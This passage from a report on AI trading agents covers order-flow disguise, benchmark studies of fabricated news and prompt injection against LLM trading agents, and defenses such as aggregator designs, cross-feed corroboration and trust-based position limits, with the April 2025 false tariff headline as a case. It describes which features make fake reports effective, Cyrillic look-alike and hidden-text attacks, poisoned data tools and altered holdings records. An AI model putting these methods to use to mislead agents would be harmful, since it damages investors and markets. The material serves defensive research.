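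Delay does lower expected profit if other people are trading on the same information. On average, half of the information behind the Swedish institutions' orders was reflected in the price after three hours. If an agent's edge faded that quickly, waiting three hours would cut it from 10 basis points to 5, and that 5-point loss is more than the account was losing to opponents. Varying the timing by a few minutes would cost far less and might be enough to break up a pattern such as an order at 9:31 every morning.

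**Venue.** A trader can spread an order over several exchanges, so that someone watching only one sees only part of it. In the Swedish data, the main exchange had 65% of trading in these stocks and its largest rival had 20%. But large trading firms watch all the exchanges, and the American securities regulator describes firms that send small test orders to different venues to find a large buyer. The trader may also get a worse price on a smaller venue. Many retail agents can't use this method because the broker decides where to send the order.

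Noise can also come from the market itself. *The Privacy Subsidy* (2026) extends Kyle's model to a market maker who sees only a blurred version of the order flow. In that model, the market maker bears the cost of the noise. A trader would prefer this to paying for his own noise, but a market maker who could choose would presumably leave or charge more.

Randomizing the direction of its trades, by sometimes trading against its own signal, is the most expensive option for an agent. It has to buy back every share it sells as a disguise, and it pays fees and the gap between buying and selling prices both times. The Swedish institutions seem to have rarely done this within an order, since 95% of the orders in the sample were all purchases or all sales. But Van Kervel and Menkveld had already removed the 11.5% of orders that were least one-sided, which would have excluded most of the traders who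 did.

The agent should draw all its random numbers from an ordinary random-number generator that opponents can't reproduce. Asking the language model to "pick a random time" is risky because another copy of the same model with the same prompt may tend to pick similar times.

### What noise can't hide

If a trader has to buy 14,142 shares, an observer who adds up the trades will eventually find out, and noise only delays the discovery. In the table of random draws, the second order exactly cancels the noise in the first, so the final position is the same in every row. Delaying discovery is valuable to the informed trader because he has finished trading by the time his second order is public, and because he could stop buying if the price rose too far.

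If observers know how much a trader must buy and by what date, randomizing the sizes and times of his orders can hide only how much he has bought so far. He would gain more by keeping the total secret, or by moving the date and accepting that his portfolio will be out of balance for a while.

Randomness doesn't repair a bad trading rule either. If Timber Hill's robot in Oslo had randomized the size of its price changes but kept the same average, the two day traders would have earned less on some cycles and more on others, but still made money. The robot needed a rule that accounted for how many shares had changed hands.

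Agents that share a model have a harder problem, because their individual noise partly cancels out. Suppose 100 agents read the same news, and each places an order that is half information and half independent noise, measured by variance. The informed parts all point the same way and add up to 100 times one agent's, while the random parts partly offset each other and grow only tenfold. Noise then makes up about 1% of the variance of the group's total order, compared with 50% for one agent. Independent random delays have the same weakness, because they spread the group's buying over a period whose length and shape an observer can learn.

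This matters even if every account is small. If 10,000 agents each buy $2,000 of the same stock, together they buy $20 million, about nine times the average Swedish institutional order. Each agent has little reason to pay for more noise, since one agent's noise doesn't visibly change the total.

An opponent might not need to see the agents' orders. He can give the same news to the same model and find out what the agents are likely to do before they have finished trading. The three models that fell for the Emulex hoax would have been easy to predict this way.

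The theory also suggests that such agents have little to protect. In Yang and Zhu's model, each investor knows something different. When several traders know the same thing, according to earlier work that Yang and Zhu cite, they compete so aggressively that the price soon reflects it. If their information overlaps only in part, the price reflects the shared part quickly and the rest slowly, so only the rest is worth hiding. An agent that uses a popular model to read widely available news would therefore gain more from having its own information or trading rule than from randomizing orders that thousands of others are also placing.

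## Cross-checking sources in the 2026 fabricated-news benchmark

A single fake headline can fool every agent that reads it through the same model. An agent can reduce this risk by checking a report before trading on it. It might use a stronger model, have several models review the report, or look for the same news in a separate source. Wang and Saxena tested stronger models and teams of models in their 2026 benchmark, and recommended comparing separate sources but did not test it.

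### What counted as a successful attack

For the main comparison, Wang and Saxena wrote 25 short fabricated items. They added each one to the news for each of 15 American stocks and ran the agent ten times on each combination, which gave 3,750 decisions. Another 3,000 decisions tested prompt injection, and smaller experiments brought the total to about 10,000. An attack succeeded if it changed the agent's action or the number of shares it ordered. The first section's figures of 62% for fabricated news and 14% for prompt injection come from these runs. In 150 runs with nothing added, the decision never changed, so the model's randomness doesn't explain these results.

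Concrete false claims, such as the arrest of a chief executive, changed 79% of decisions, while vague statements that opinion had turned against a stock changed 51%. Two of the concrete claims, each about 30 words long, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run.

An attack's success also depended on what the agent was about to do. A made-up panel of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have done nothing, but only 12% when it was about to buy, because the real indicators in its prompt already supported the purchase. Concrete false claims changed 69% of decisions in the first situation and 100% in the second.

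A defense can look much better when the agent has no plan to trade than when it is about to. In a test on five stocks, telling the agent to trade only when highly confident cut attack success from 55% to 28%. The instruction stopped every attack on the three stocks the agent had no plan to buy, but made no difference on the two it was going to buy.

### Why the text alone is not enough

A filter that reads only the text can't tell a fake report of an arrest from a genuine one worded similarly, so if it blocks 80% of such fakes, it also blocks about 80% of the genuine reports. It can still catch clumsy fakes, but a language model can, for less than a cent, write a fake that looks like ordinary news.

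Wang and Saxena changed one feature of a fake report at a time to find which ones made it convincing. Their original arrest report worked every time. It never worked when they removed either the named source or the urgent phrasing, although the claim was the same. Adding a phrase such as "unconfirmed reports suggest" cut success by 60 to 80%. They tried each report on only one stock, with five runs per version, so the exact figures are uncertain.

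Based on this finding, an owner could strip sources and urgent phrasing from everything the agent reads. Fake news would lose most of its influence on the agent, but so would genuine breaking news, which has the same features.

Text filters do work against tampering that leaves a trace. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered genuine headlines in ways a human reader wouldn't notice, either by hiding extra words in the web page's code or by replacing letters in a company's name with Cyrillic look-alikes. They also wrote a small program that changes the Cyrillic letters back before the model reads the headline. It stopped all their look-alike attacks and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. An attacker could switch to look-alikes that the program doesn't cover, but cleaning text this way adds almost no delay and blocks no genuine news.

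### What a stronger model adds

Wang and Saxena gave five of their strongest fakes to three OpenAI models, on five stocks each. The fakes changed 65% of decisions by GPT-4o-mini, 44% by the larger GPT-4o, and 45% by GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering.

GPT-4o ignored every fake indicator panel and every item that claimed several sources agreed, because these conflicted with the real data in its prompt. It acted on 93% of the concrete false claims, which nothing in the prompt contradicted. GPT-5 acted on only 43% of the concrete false claims, but on 60% of the fake indicator panels. Each rate comes from only five or ten pairings of a fake item with a stock, so the differences between types of fake may be partly due to chance.

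A better model can notice when a report contradicts its other information, but it can't tell from its prompt whether the police arrested someone last night. Newer models may be more skeptical than GPT-5, which is more than a year old, but they face the same problem. The three current models that sold everything in response to the Emulex press release had no way to check it.

The way a test presents the fake can also make a model look safer than it is. Wang and Saxena labeled the fake as adversarial in most of their experiments. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labeled fake, but changed 46% of its decisions when the same text appeared as an ordinary headline. Three other models from OpenAI and Google changed 60 to 72% of their decisions in the unlabeled test. GPT-5 saw only labeled fakes, so its 45% may be too low.

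### Why an aggregator helped and a debate did not

Wang and Saxena also divided the decision among several model calls, each with its own role. They tested three arrangements, all ending with the same trader prompt:

- In the chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to the trader.
- In the aggregator design, three analysts look at the company's fundamentals, its price chart and market sentiment. An aggregator combines their reports into one assessment for the trader.
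- In the debate, three analysts form their own views and then discuss them for two rounds. The trader reads the whole discussion.

The table gives the share of attacks that changed the trader's action.

| Type of fabricated item | Single model | Chain | Aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete false claim | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Vague sentiment | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| Selected evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
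| Made-up indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Several invented sources | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| Average | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |

With all of these designs, the fake news reached an intermediate report in every run, but the designs differed in what the trader did next. According to Wang and Saxena, the aggregator compared the claim with the other analysts' views and the real indicators, then passed on a hedged summary. This fits their wording experiment, in which a hedge alone removed most of a fake's effect.

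In the debate, the analysts repeated the claim to one another until they seemed to agree, and the trader treated their agreement as support for it. An attacker can benefit from this without knowing about the debate. Wang and Saxena's plain fake already succeeded against the debate 97% of the time, so adding a false statement that analysts were unanimous raised the success rate only to 100%.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The debate's trader read the full discussion, while the aggregator's trader read a summary, so the summary itself may explain much of the difference between them. The test was also small, with eight stocks, one fake of each type and five runs per combination. The designs might also have traded differently without an attack. Measured against each design's own normal decisions, attack success was 10% for the aggregator, 31% for the chain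 and 84% for the debate.

The aggregator also had no way to check whether a claim was true. Its three analysts read the same feed, so it could not have distinguished a genuine report of an arrest from the fake one, and may well have toned down both.

### A second study with different results

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested similar designs in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* and concluded that none is inherently robust. Their agents traded Bitcoin and four large technology stocks over 61 trading days in early 2026. One analyst read prices, another read social media and a third read news. In the fabricated-news test, the attacker replaced a tenth of the news articles with fakes, which only the news analyst saw.

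An attack counted as successful only if it produced the action the attacker wanted, on a day when the system would otherwise have done something else. This is stricter than counting any change, so the rates below aren't comparable with those in the previous table. "Peer revision" means that the analysts rewrote their reports after reading each other's.

| How the system decides | GPT-4.1, fakes urging a sale | GPT-4.1, fakes urging a purchase | Qwen3, fakes urging a sale | Qwen3, fakes urging a purchase |
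|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the analysts | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
| Peer revision, then one decision model | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
| One decision model reads all three reports | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

The design in the last row is the closest to Wang and Saxena's aggregator and never has the lowest rate. Peer revision, which resembles a debate, did well with GPT-4.1 and badly with Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model. The Qwen3 figures for purchases are less reliable because the system was already set to buy on most days, which left 45 to 106 cases per design.

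With GPT-4.1, majority voting worked better against fake news meant to trigger a sale than against fake news meant to trigger a purchase. The analysts rarely voted to sell, so the other two outvoted a news analyst misled by a fake story. But on 45% of the days when an attacker could push the system to buy, at least one of the other analysts already favored buying, so the misled analyst's vote made a majority. When the attacker reached two of the three analysts, the attack's success rate rose to 69%.

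Dividing the work among several models still helped on average. Across three kinds of attack that urged a purchase, the attacks succeeded 70% of the time against a single GPT-4.1 agent and between 29% and 48% of the time against the four team designs. The improvement was smaller with Qwen3, from 88% to between 60% and 82%. The extra models didn't help when the attacker could tamper with the last model's input. In a separate pipeline where a risk manager made the final decision, instructions added to the risk manager's input succeeded on more than 95% of days.

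The two studies differ in too many ways to identify one cause, but a likely one is that all the analysts in Wang and Saxena's debate worked from the feed that contained the fabricated news. In the design by Na and colleagues, two of the three analysts had read something else and could dispute it.

### Why two copies of a story add no evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a second source is worth. It works with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

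odds after a report = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

In an invented example, the odds that a particular chief executive was under arrest by this morning are 1 to 10,000. A news feed carries the story 80% of the time if it is true and 0.02% of the time if it is false. The report is therefore 4,000 times as likely to appear if the story is true, so one report raises the odds to 0.4 to 1, a probability of 29%.

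If a second feed gathers its news independently and is equally reliable, its report multiplies the odds by 4,000 again, raising them to 1,600 to 1, and the claim is almost certainly true. If the second feed copies the first, its report would appear whether the claim was true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 29% no matter how many copies the agent finds.

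Many real feeds lie in between. Suppose an attacker who gets a fake story into one feed has a 50% chance of getting it into each of the others. Each additional report then multiplies the odds that the story is real by only 1.6 (0.8 ÷ 0.5).

| What the agent finds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| One report | 29% |
| One report and four copies of it | 29% |
| Five reports from feeds that often pick up the same fakes | 72% |
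| Two reports from independent feeds | 99.9% |

The same reasoning applies to asking several models for their opinion. Wang and Saxena's review cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

Reading more news doesn't help either if none of it is relevant to the claim. Wang and Saxena surrounded a fake with up to 240 other headlines about the market in general, and the fake still changed the decision every time on all three stocks they tested. They left the more interesting case, in which genuine reports about the same company contradict the fake, for future work.

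Yan and colleagues showed that seemingly separate sources can share a single point of failure. Their agent got both prices and news through data tools that the attacker had replaced, so checking one against the other wouldn't have helped. The false data showed Microsoft down 61% at $200 and Apple down 60% at $100, and the agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. A price quote directly from the broker would have exposed the fraud.

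To judge whether reports are independent, an agent has to check where each outlet got its information. Five articles that quote the same social-media post count as one source, but an official court record and an article by a reporter who called the company count as two, even if they appear on the same website.

Requiring two sources also blocks some genuine news. In the invented example, each feed misses a fifth of true stories, so only 64% of them appear in both of two independent feeds. Accepting a story that appears in any two of three independent feeds raises this to 90%, compared with 80% for a single feed. Fakes would still rarely get through, but the owner would have to pay for three feeds.

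A story's absence from a second feed is informative only once that feed has had time to carry it. If the second feed normally carries 80% of true stories and hasn't carried this one by the evening, the probability that the story is true falls from 29% to 7%. A minute after the first report, there might be only a 10% chance that the second feed would have carried a true story yet, so its absence lowers the probability only to 26%.

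Wang and Saxena proposed corroborating reports across separate feeds as the stronger form of what the aggregator does. None of the 15 academic designs in their earlier review both checks a report's source and compares the report with other outlets, so no one has measured how well this works for a trading agent or how often seemingly independent feeds carry the same fake report.

### Comparing defenses at the same false-positive rate

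A filter that blocks all news has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the false-positive rate. Most filters have an adjustable threshold, and tightening it stops more fakes but also blocks more genuine items. Wang and Saxena therefore want researchers to compare defenses on realistic news at the same false-positive rate, and to publish how both rates change across the full range of thresholds.

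The benchmark results provide two reference points for future tests. The undefended agent has an attack success rate of 62% and blocks no news. The aggregator has an attack success rate of about 10% and an estimated false-positive rate of about zero. A filter that had to block 20% of genuine news to match the aggregator's attack success rate would be a poor substitute.

The estimate of zero is weak, though. It rests on eight stocks, where the aggregator and the single model made the same decisions when there was no attack. Even if those were eight independent trials, a true false-positive rate of 31% would produce no errors about 5% of the time. On seven of the eight stocks, the normal decision was not to trade, so the aggregator had only one trade to block. The paper doesn't test the aggregator on genuine news as dramatic as the fakes, where false positives would probably be most common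 and most expensive.

Even a low false-positive rate can block many genuine items when fakes are rare. With a 5% false-positive rate, an agent that reads 1,000 genuine items for every fake would lose 50 of them. Most would never have led to a trade, so the cost might be small, but it could be large if they included the few that moved prices. Two defenses with the same false-positive rate can therefore have very different effects on profit, as with the strict news filter in the first section.

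### How much money a fake takes

A fake story that changes the agent's decision doesn't necessarily lose it money, because the result depends on how prices move. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of prices for six stocks, with $10,000 of the agent's own money and $10,000 of borrowing. A single fake changed the final balance by an average of $30 or $125, depending on whether it was positive or negative. When they repeated a positive fake throughout the period, the agent finished with $1,309 more on average than without the attack, because most of the stocks rose. Repeated negative fakes cost it $309. The simulation didn't include an attacker trading against the agent, which is the usual reason to plant a fake.

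Na and colleagues also found little connection between attack success and losses. In a $100,000 account, each attempt to change one day's decision with fabricated news raised the final balance by an average of $4. Fakes that continued for the whole three months did more damage. They cut the majority-vote design's advantage over holding the asset from 12.3 percentage points to 0.3, and cut the advantage of the design with one decision model from 5.4 points to 1.4. An owner who chose the design with the best normal return would have picked the one that lost most under attack. These figures exclude trading costs.

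Rizvani and colleagues did include trading costs, and a single day's attack caused larger losses in their test. Their system traded ten large American stocks for 14 months with $1 million. It combined a price forecast with FinBERT, a small language model that scores headlines. Without an attack, it returned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% when it ignored the headlines. Altering one stock's headlines on one day lowered the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points with look-alike letters and 3.2 points with hidden text. The effect ranged from a 17.7-point loss to a 4.6-point gain because one changed trade affected the cash available for all later trades.

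These results suggest that reading news can be worthwhile even if an attack occasionally succeeds. The headlines added 11.3 points, and an average attack erased about a third of that gain. But the results cover only one system over one period, and the attacker had to alter headlines before they reached the system, which is harder than posting a rumor.

Replacing FinBERT with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, reduced the average effect of either attack to 0.7 points or less, but it also lowered the return without an attack by 2.4 points. On these figures, switching to o3 to avoid the look-alike attack would improve the expected return only if an attack during the 14 months was more likely than not. The program that cleans up the letters would stop the same attack without giving up the 2.4 points.

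In the one-month test by Yan and colleagues from the first section, replacing genuine news with fakes reduced the agent's return by 6.3 points. Their most dramatic result, a 61% loss, came instead from altering another agent's record of its holdings so that it still listed shares the agent had already sold. The agent kept selling and built up a huge bet on falling prices while the market rose. The true record was intact in a separate file, and comparing the two would have revealed the problem. Cross-checking is easy in this case because the broker already has a record of what the account holds.

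### Model calls, feeds and delay

Wang and Saxena put the cost of one call to GPT-4o-mini at about $0.0005. The aggregator design uses five calls per decision instead of one. An agent that decides on 15 stocks every trading day would make about 315 decisions a month, which would cost $0.79 if the calls are of similar length. More capable models cost 10 to 100 times as much per call, or $8 to $79 a month. The invented account from the first section loses $80 a month to all its opponents, so it could easily afford GPT-4o-mini but probably not the most expensive model.

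A second news feed may cost much more than the model calls. Rizvani and colleagues bought their headlines from Refinitiv, a financial data company, but don't report the price. If a feed cost $1,000 a month, it would add 50 basis points to the costs of an account that trades $200,000 a month, but only 0.05 basis points for a fund that trades $200 million. Even if the feed stopped every attack, the small account couldn't justify paying more than $80 a month for protection alone.

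Paying for a news feed doesn't guarantee that it's accurate. Refinitiv doesn't promise news free of inaccuracies in its terms of service, which Rizvani and colleagues quote. A paid feed might also draw on the same reports as the free one the agent already has. Before buying, an owner could compare a few weeks of items from both and count how often the paid feed has its own source.

Delay may be the biggest drawback, but none of these studies measured it. The benchmark by Wang and Saxena uses daily prices, so an extra minute makes no difference to its results. They expect elaborate designs to take minutes per decision, but an aggregator could take less because the three analysts can work at the same time, so the trader waits for three calls in a row instead of five. With a fast model, that might take only seconds. A faster model can't remove the delay from comparing separate feeds, because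 the agent has to wait for the second outlet to publish.

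## Waiting for confirmation in the April 2025 tariff headlines

Waiting for another source to confirm a report can keep an agent from trading on false news, but the price may move while it waits. On April 7, 2025, American stocks jumped on a false report that President Trump was considering a pause in his new tariffs, then fell back when the White House denied it. On April 9, Trump announced a pause, and most of the day's huge gain came within minutes.

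### The false report of April 7

On April 2, Trump had announced tariffs on nearly all of America's trading partners, and stocks had been falling since. Czopek (2025) reconstructed the events of April 7 for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*. The time of the Reuters headline comes from NBC News. All times are Eastern.

| Time | Event |
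|---|---|
| 8:30 | A Fox News host asks Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, about a 90-day pause. He answers that "the president is going to decide what the president's going to decide" |
| 10:09 | Stocks start to rise |
| 10:11 | An account on X with nearly 700 followers posts that, according to Hassett, Trump is considering a 90-day pause for every country except China |
| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg," an anonymous account with 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, repeats the claim |
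| 10:14 | Anchors on the business channel CNBC mention it, and the website ForexLive warns that its source is unclear |
| 10:20 | Reuters publishes a headline based on CNBC's report |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House press secretary has called the story "fake news" |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X also denies it |

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, went from a loss of 1,700 points to a gain of more than 800, then back to a loss of 629, according to AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025). Stocks swung 8% in about 30 minutes, according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025). NBC News reports that many of the investors who reacted use software that scans headlines for buy or sell signals.

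An agent that required a second outlet to carry the headline would have had both CNBC and Reuters by 10:20, 13 minutes before the denial. But neither outlet had its own source, and nor did the news service Benzinga, which also carried the headline. CNBC was trying to explain why stocks were rising, and Reuters was relying on CNBC. Benzinga later blamed X, 404 Media reported.

Rising prices were no better as confirmation, because traders were probably buying in response to the same headline. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told *The Wall Street Journal* that the headline had seemed credible "given the market movement." Nobody has established where the claim began. The owner of the account that posted it at 10:11 said they had traded on the price swing, but NBC News couldn't confirm that the claim originated with that account.

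### The real announcement of April 9

Two days later, Trump announced in a social-media post that he was pausing most of the tariffs for 90 days and raising those on China to 125%. Convex's *Trump pauses tariffs, S&P 500 rallies 9.5% in largest single-day gain* (2025), a market summary, gives the time of the post as 1:18 p.m.

The Dow went from a loss of about 350 points to a gain of 2,700 within minutes, according to ABC News' *S&P 500 soars 9.5% to one of its biggest gains since WWII* (2025). Traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange were still shouting to one another, asking whether the news was true, Menton reported for Bloomberg in *'Is it real?!' NYSE trading floor erupts as Trump pauses tariffs*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also confirmed the tariff pause to reporters.

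The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, was up more than 7% at 2:30 p.m. and closed up 9.5% at 5,456.90. Someone who bought at 2:30 so earned at most 2.3% by the close. The Dow ended the day up 2,963 points, only 263 more than it had gained in the first few minutes.

### Three rules on both days

Suppose an agent buys a fund that follows the Dow. On April 7 it sells after the denial, with the index down 629 points, and on April 9 it sells at the close. Suppose also that a fast agent buys halfway through each jump and a slow one buys at the top, since the reports don't give minute-by-minute prices. Under the third rule, the agent invests a quarter of its money at the halfway price and the rest once it has confirmation, which on April 9 comes after the jump. The table leaves out fees.

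| Rule | April 7 | April 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, fast agent | −0.5% | +4.6% |
| Act at once, slow agent | −3.7% | +0.7% |
| Wait for the issuer's own statement and read it directly | No trade | +4.6% |
| Wait for the issuer's own statement but learn of it after the jump | No trade | +0.7% |
| Invest a quarter at once and the rest after confirmation | −0.1% | +1.6% |

Acting immediately worked well only if the agent was fast. If the Dow had already recovered some of its 1,700-point loss before the rumor, the fast agent too would have paid more on April 7 and lost more than 0.5%.

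The best rule was to wait for a statement from the issuer, meaning whoever has the authority to make the news true. On April 9, the president's post was the news, so an agent that read his account directly lost no time. An agent that waited for reporters to confirm the post would have missed most of the gain. The agent also has to check the original statement, because a headline can misquote a named official, as the April 7 headline misquoted Hassett. His interview had been public for more than an hour and a half, so an agent with a transcript could have seen, without waiting for a denial, that he hadn't said what the headline claimed.

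### When waiting pays

A short calculation shows when an agent should wait. Let q be the share of reports that are false. Acting at once earns g₀ on a true report and loses L on a false one. Waiting earns g_w on a true report, and nothing on a false one if the check catches it. The average results are:

acting at once: (1 − q)g₀ − qL

waiting: (1 − q)g_w

Acting at once is better when (1 − q)(g₀ − g_w) is greater than qL, which means when

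q < (g₀ − g_w) / (g₀ − g_w + L)

If a true report earns 2% at once and 0.5% after waiting, and a false one costs 3%, the threshold is 1.5 ÷ 4.5, so an agent should act at once if fewer than one third of such reports are false. For the fast agent in the tariff example, the threshold is 89%, because the pause was worth so much and the false report cost it so little. For the slow agent, it is zero, because by the time it acts, it gains nothing by not waiting.

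A poor check makes waiting less useful. If half of all false reports pass it and still cost 3%, waiting avoids only half the losses, and the probability of a false report above which waiting is worthwhile rises from one third to one half. A check that required two news outlets would have missed the false report on April 7.

The expected profit from taking a small position first lies between those of the other two choices, in proportion to how much the agent invests at once, so it can't be the highest unless the other two are equal. With the same figures, investing a quarter at once earns 0.875% on a true report and loses 0.75% on a false one. A small first position can still be sensible when the owner doesn't know q, because it limits the damage from a bad estimate.

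### Why past frequencies are a poor guide

An owner might estimate q from the share of a source's past reports that turned out to be false. This works for honest mistakes, but an attacker can raise that share by posting more fakes. If a feed has carried 100 genuine reports and 2 fakes, 48 more fakes would raise the share to a third, and a language model can write all 48 for less than 50 cents.

The threshold may also be far lower than a third. The invented account from the first section has a gross edge of 10 basis points per dollar traded and pays 5 basis points in costs, so it keeps 0.1% on a purchase and sale combined. If waiting eliminated that profit, and a false report cost the account 3% plus the same trading costs, acting at once would be better only if no more than about 3% of reports were false. Two more fakes among the 102 reports would push the share above that level.

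An attacker can also make each fake unusually expensive by choosing a dramatic claim and posting it when the agent has cash to invest. In the fabricated-news benchmark, a successful fake typically led the agent to commit $16,000. A 3% loss on that is $480. An average genuine trade of the same size would earn the invented account $16 after costs, so it would take about 30 of them to make up for one fake.

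The loss on a fake headline also depends on how many others trade on it. If nobody else reacts, the price barely moves and the agent can usually exit, losing little more than its trading costs. If thousands of agents buy on the same fake, they push the price up and lose when it falls back. An owner who tests the agent alone on historical prices would therefore underestimate L.

### How quickly news profits disappear

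Most news moves prices much less than the tariff announcement did. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 1984 and 2002 that found prices react to company news within minutes. The paper's own test comes closest to varying the delay. The researchers gave AI models news about S&P 500 companies and asked how each stock would perform. The models returned probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The researchers settled on their analysis before looking at the results for January to July 2026, which covered 13,748 cases of important news before the market opened.

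The models read this news at 9:15 a.m., 15 minutes before the open. For the three commercial models, the daily rank correlation between their ratings and the stocks' overnight moves averaged 0.074 to 0.077, where zero means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The correlation with price moves from the open to the close was about zero. The paper also gives 10:00 a.m. results for three models. None significantly predicted the rest of the move, and one rated nearly all the news the same.

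Even the overnight figures don't represent available profit, because early trading begins at 4:00 a.m. and part of the move had already happened when the models were given the news. The commercial models also came out after the test period, and with the company's name removed, they still picked the right one out of four in 62% to 74% of cases. Their training data may therefore have included what happened next. That should have made their forecasts look better, so the lack of any result after the open is fairly convincing.

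Lopez-Lira and Tang (*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, 2023) are more optimistic about what remains after the first reaction. In the October 2025 version of their paper, the model has a hit rate of about 90% for the initial reaction, which an ordinary trader can't capture. It also predicts a smaller later move, mainly in small stocks and after bad news. According to Dehkordi and colleagues, trading on that later move becomes unprofitable at costs of 20 basis points per purchase and sale. The invented account pays 10 basis points, so it might still make money, but Lopez-Lira and Tang find that returns fall as more investors use language models.

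Some of the measured profit may also come from the model's memory. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) repeats the headline test and finds that each step up in the model's rating goes with a 0.21% higher return the next day. But a prompt that tests what the model remembers also predicts returns on its own, and an agent trading on future news can't use that memory.

Bad earnings news seems to lose most of its trading value by the next morning. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reports an average next-day fall of 0.79% relative to the market after such news. Only 0.08% appears to have been left for someone who traded at the next open, an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero. That wouldn't cover a trading cost of 0.10%, so waiting until the open would amount to not trading on the news.

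Rumors offer the most direct comparison with waiting for confirmation. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026) follows 17,510 rumors about American stocks, each until the next report of the same kind that wasn't a rumor. The table gives average market-adjusted returns in the direction of the rumor.

| Period | All rumors | Rumors of mergers and acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
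| Day of the rumor | +0.36% | +0.24% |
| Between the rumor and the later report | −0.09% | −0.32% |
| Day of the later report | +0.01% | −0.10% |
| Next five trading days | −0.14% | −0.16% |

An agent that waited for the later report would have gained almost nothing on average. But the later report didn't necessarily confirm the rumor, so these averages mix rumors that came true with rumors that didn't. The study also used only daily closing prices, so the 0.36% may include movement from before the rumor appeared. Journalists often write about stocks that are already moving.

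An agent gives up less profit by waiting when the news contains hard numbers. Kargarzadeh and colleagues found that prices moved another 0.22% in the direction of earnings news between the sixth and twentieth trading days, compared with similar stocks. Price moves on product launch news partly reversed over the same period. An agent could spend an hour checking an earnings figure and still trade on the slow movement, although 0.22% over three weeks leaves little after trading costs.

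None of these tests compares a one-minute delay with a five-minute delay. To measure what a particular check costs, an owner would have to record the price when each report arrives and again when the check finishes.

### Acting only on signed or filed statements

Under a stricter version of the rule that did best in April, the agent would accept only statements it can trace to the issuer. These could include a company's filing on the securities regulator's website or a statement with a digital signature. The issuer creates the signature with a secret key, and the agent checks it with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the text. Before trading, the agent also has to confirm that the statement supports the claim in the headline.

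Such a check looks at where a report came from instead of how convincing it sounds. Wang and Saxena see only one alternative, the agent's own market data, which would have been misleading on April 7 because prices were already rising.

The drawback is that many important facts never come from the company concerned, or come late. A company may not announce that the police are investigating its chief executive, so the agent would have to accept courts, prosecutors and reporters as sources too. American companies must report many major events, but they generally have four business days to file. Even the April 9 announcement was an ordinary social-media post, so an agent that required a separate signature would have had to wait.

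An attacker who controls an official account can also defeat the rule. On April 23, 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Wang and Saxena report that the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. An agent that required a statement from the White House would have ignored the post, but it would have accepted the same message from a hijacked White House account. Requiring a cryptographic signature would help only if the attacker hadn't also stolen the signing key.

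A genuine statement can still be false or later reversed. On April 7, the White House dismissed talk of a 90-day pause as fake news, and two days later the president announced one. An agent that treated the denial as a reliable forecast and bet on falling prices would have lost heavily. Companies also have reason to exaggerate, and Kargarzadeh and colleagues found some evidence that stocks lose their gains after positive press releases.

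Genuine statements can also be hard to interpret. At 9:37 a.m. on April 9, Trump posted "THIS IS A GREAT TIME TO BUY!!! DJT," as ABC News reported. The tariff pause came less than four hours later, and an agent that bought the Dow on the post would have earned about 8% by the close. But the post didn't mention tariffs, and an agent that buys whenever a politician praises the market could lose money even when the posts are genuine.

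### Limiting positions by trust in the source

Instead of ignoring every unconfirmed report, an agent can invest less when it trusts the source less. One simple way to set the position size is to divide the average loss the agent will accept per report by q × L. In this invented example, the agent accepts an average loss of $10, and a false report costs 3% of the position.

| Source | Assumed false share | Largest position | Loss if the report is false |
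|---|---|---|---|
| Official account | 2% | $16,667 | $500 |
| News agency | 10% | $3,333 | $100 |
| Anonymous account | One third | $1,000 | $30 |

The method limits losses least where a fake would be most convincing. A hijacked official account would cost this agent $500, because the agent trusts official accounts most. A second limit could hold the loss on any single unconfirmed report to $100, which would cap the position at $3,333 even for official news. The agent could add to the position after confirmation, but by then it would have missed most of a jump like the one on April 9.

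An account's record of accuracy can also be misleading. The Walter Bloomberg account had a reputation for reliability before it repeated the false headline. An attacker could build a similar reputation by copying genuine headlines for months, then profit from a single fake one. The agent therefore shouldn't raise its limits just because an account has been accurate so far, particularly if the account only repeats what others have published.

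An attacker with low-trust accounts could instead post ten fakes about ten different stocks. Each trade would stay within the $1,000 limit, but the agent could end up with $10,000 in false trades and a $300 loss. The agent also needs a limit on its total unconfirmed positions, and software outside the language model has to enforce it.

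## Batch auctions on the Taiwan Stock Exchange and CoW Swap

An agent that waits for confirmation gives faster traders a head start. A batch auction removes small head starts by collecting orders for a fixed interval, which can be as short as a tenth of a second, and then filling them together at one price.

### How a batch sets its price

Suppose three buyers and three sellers each want to trade one unit of the same share, and all six orders arrive during one interval.

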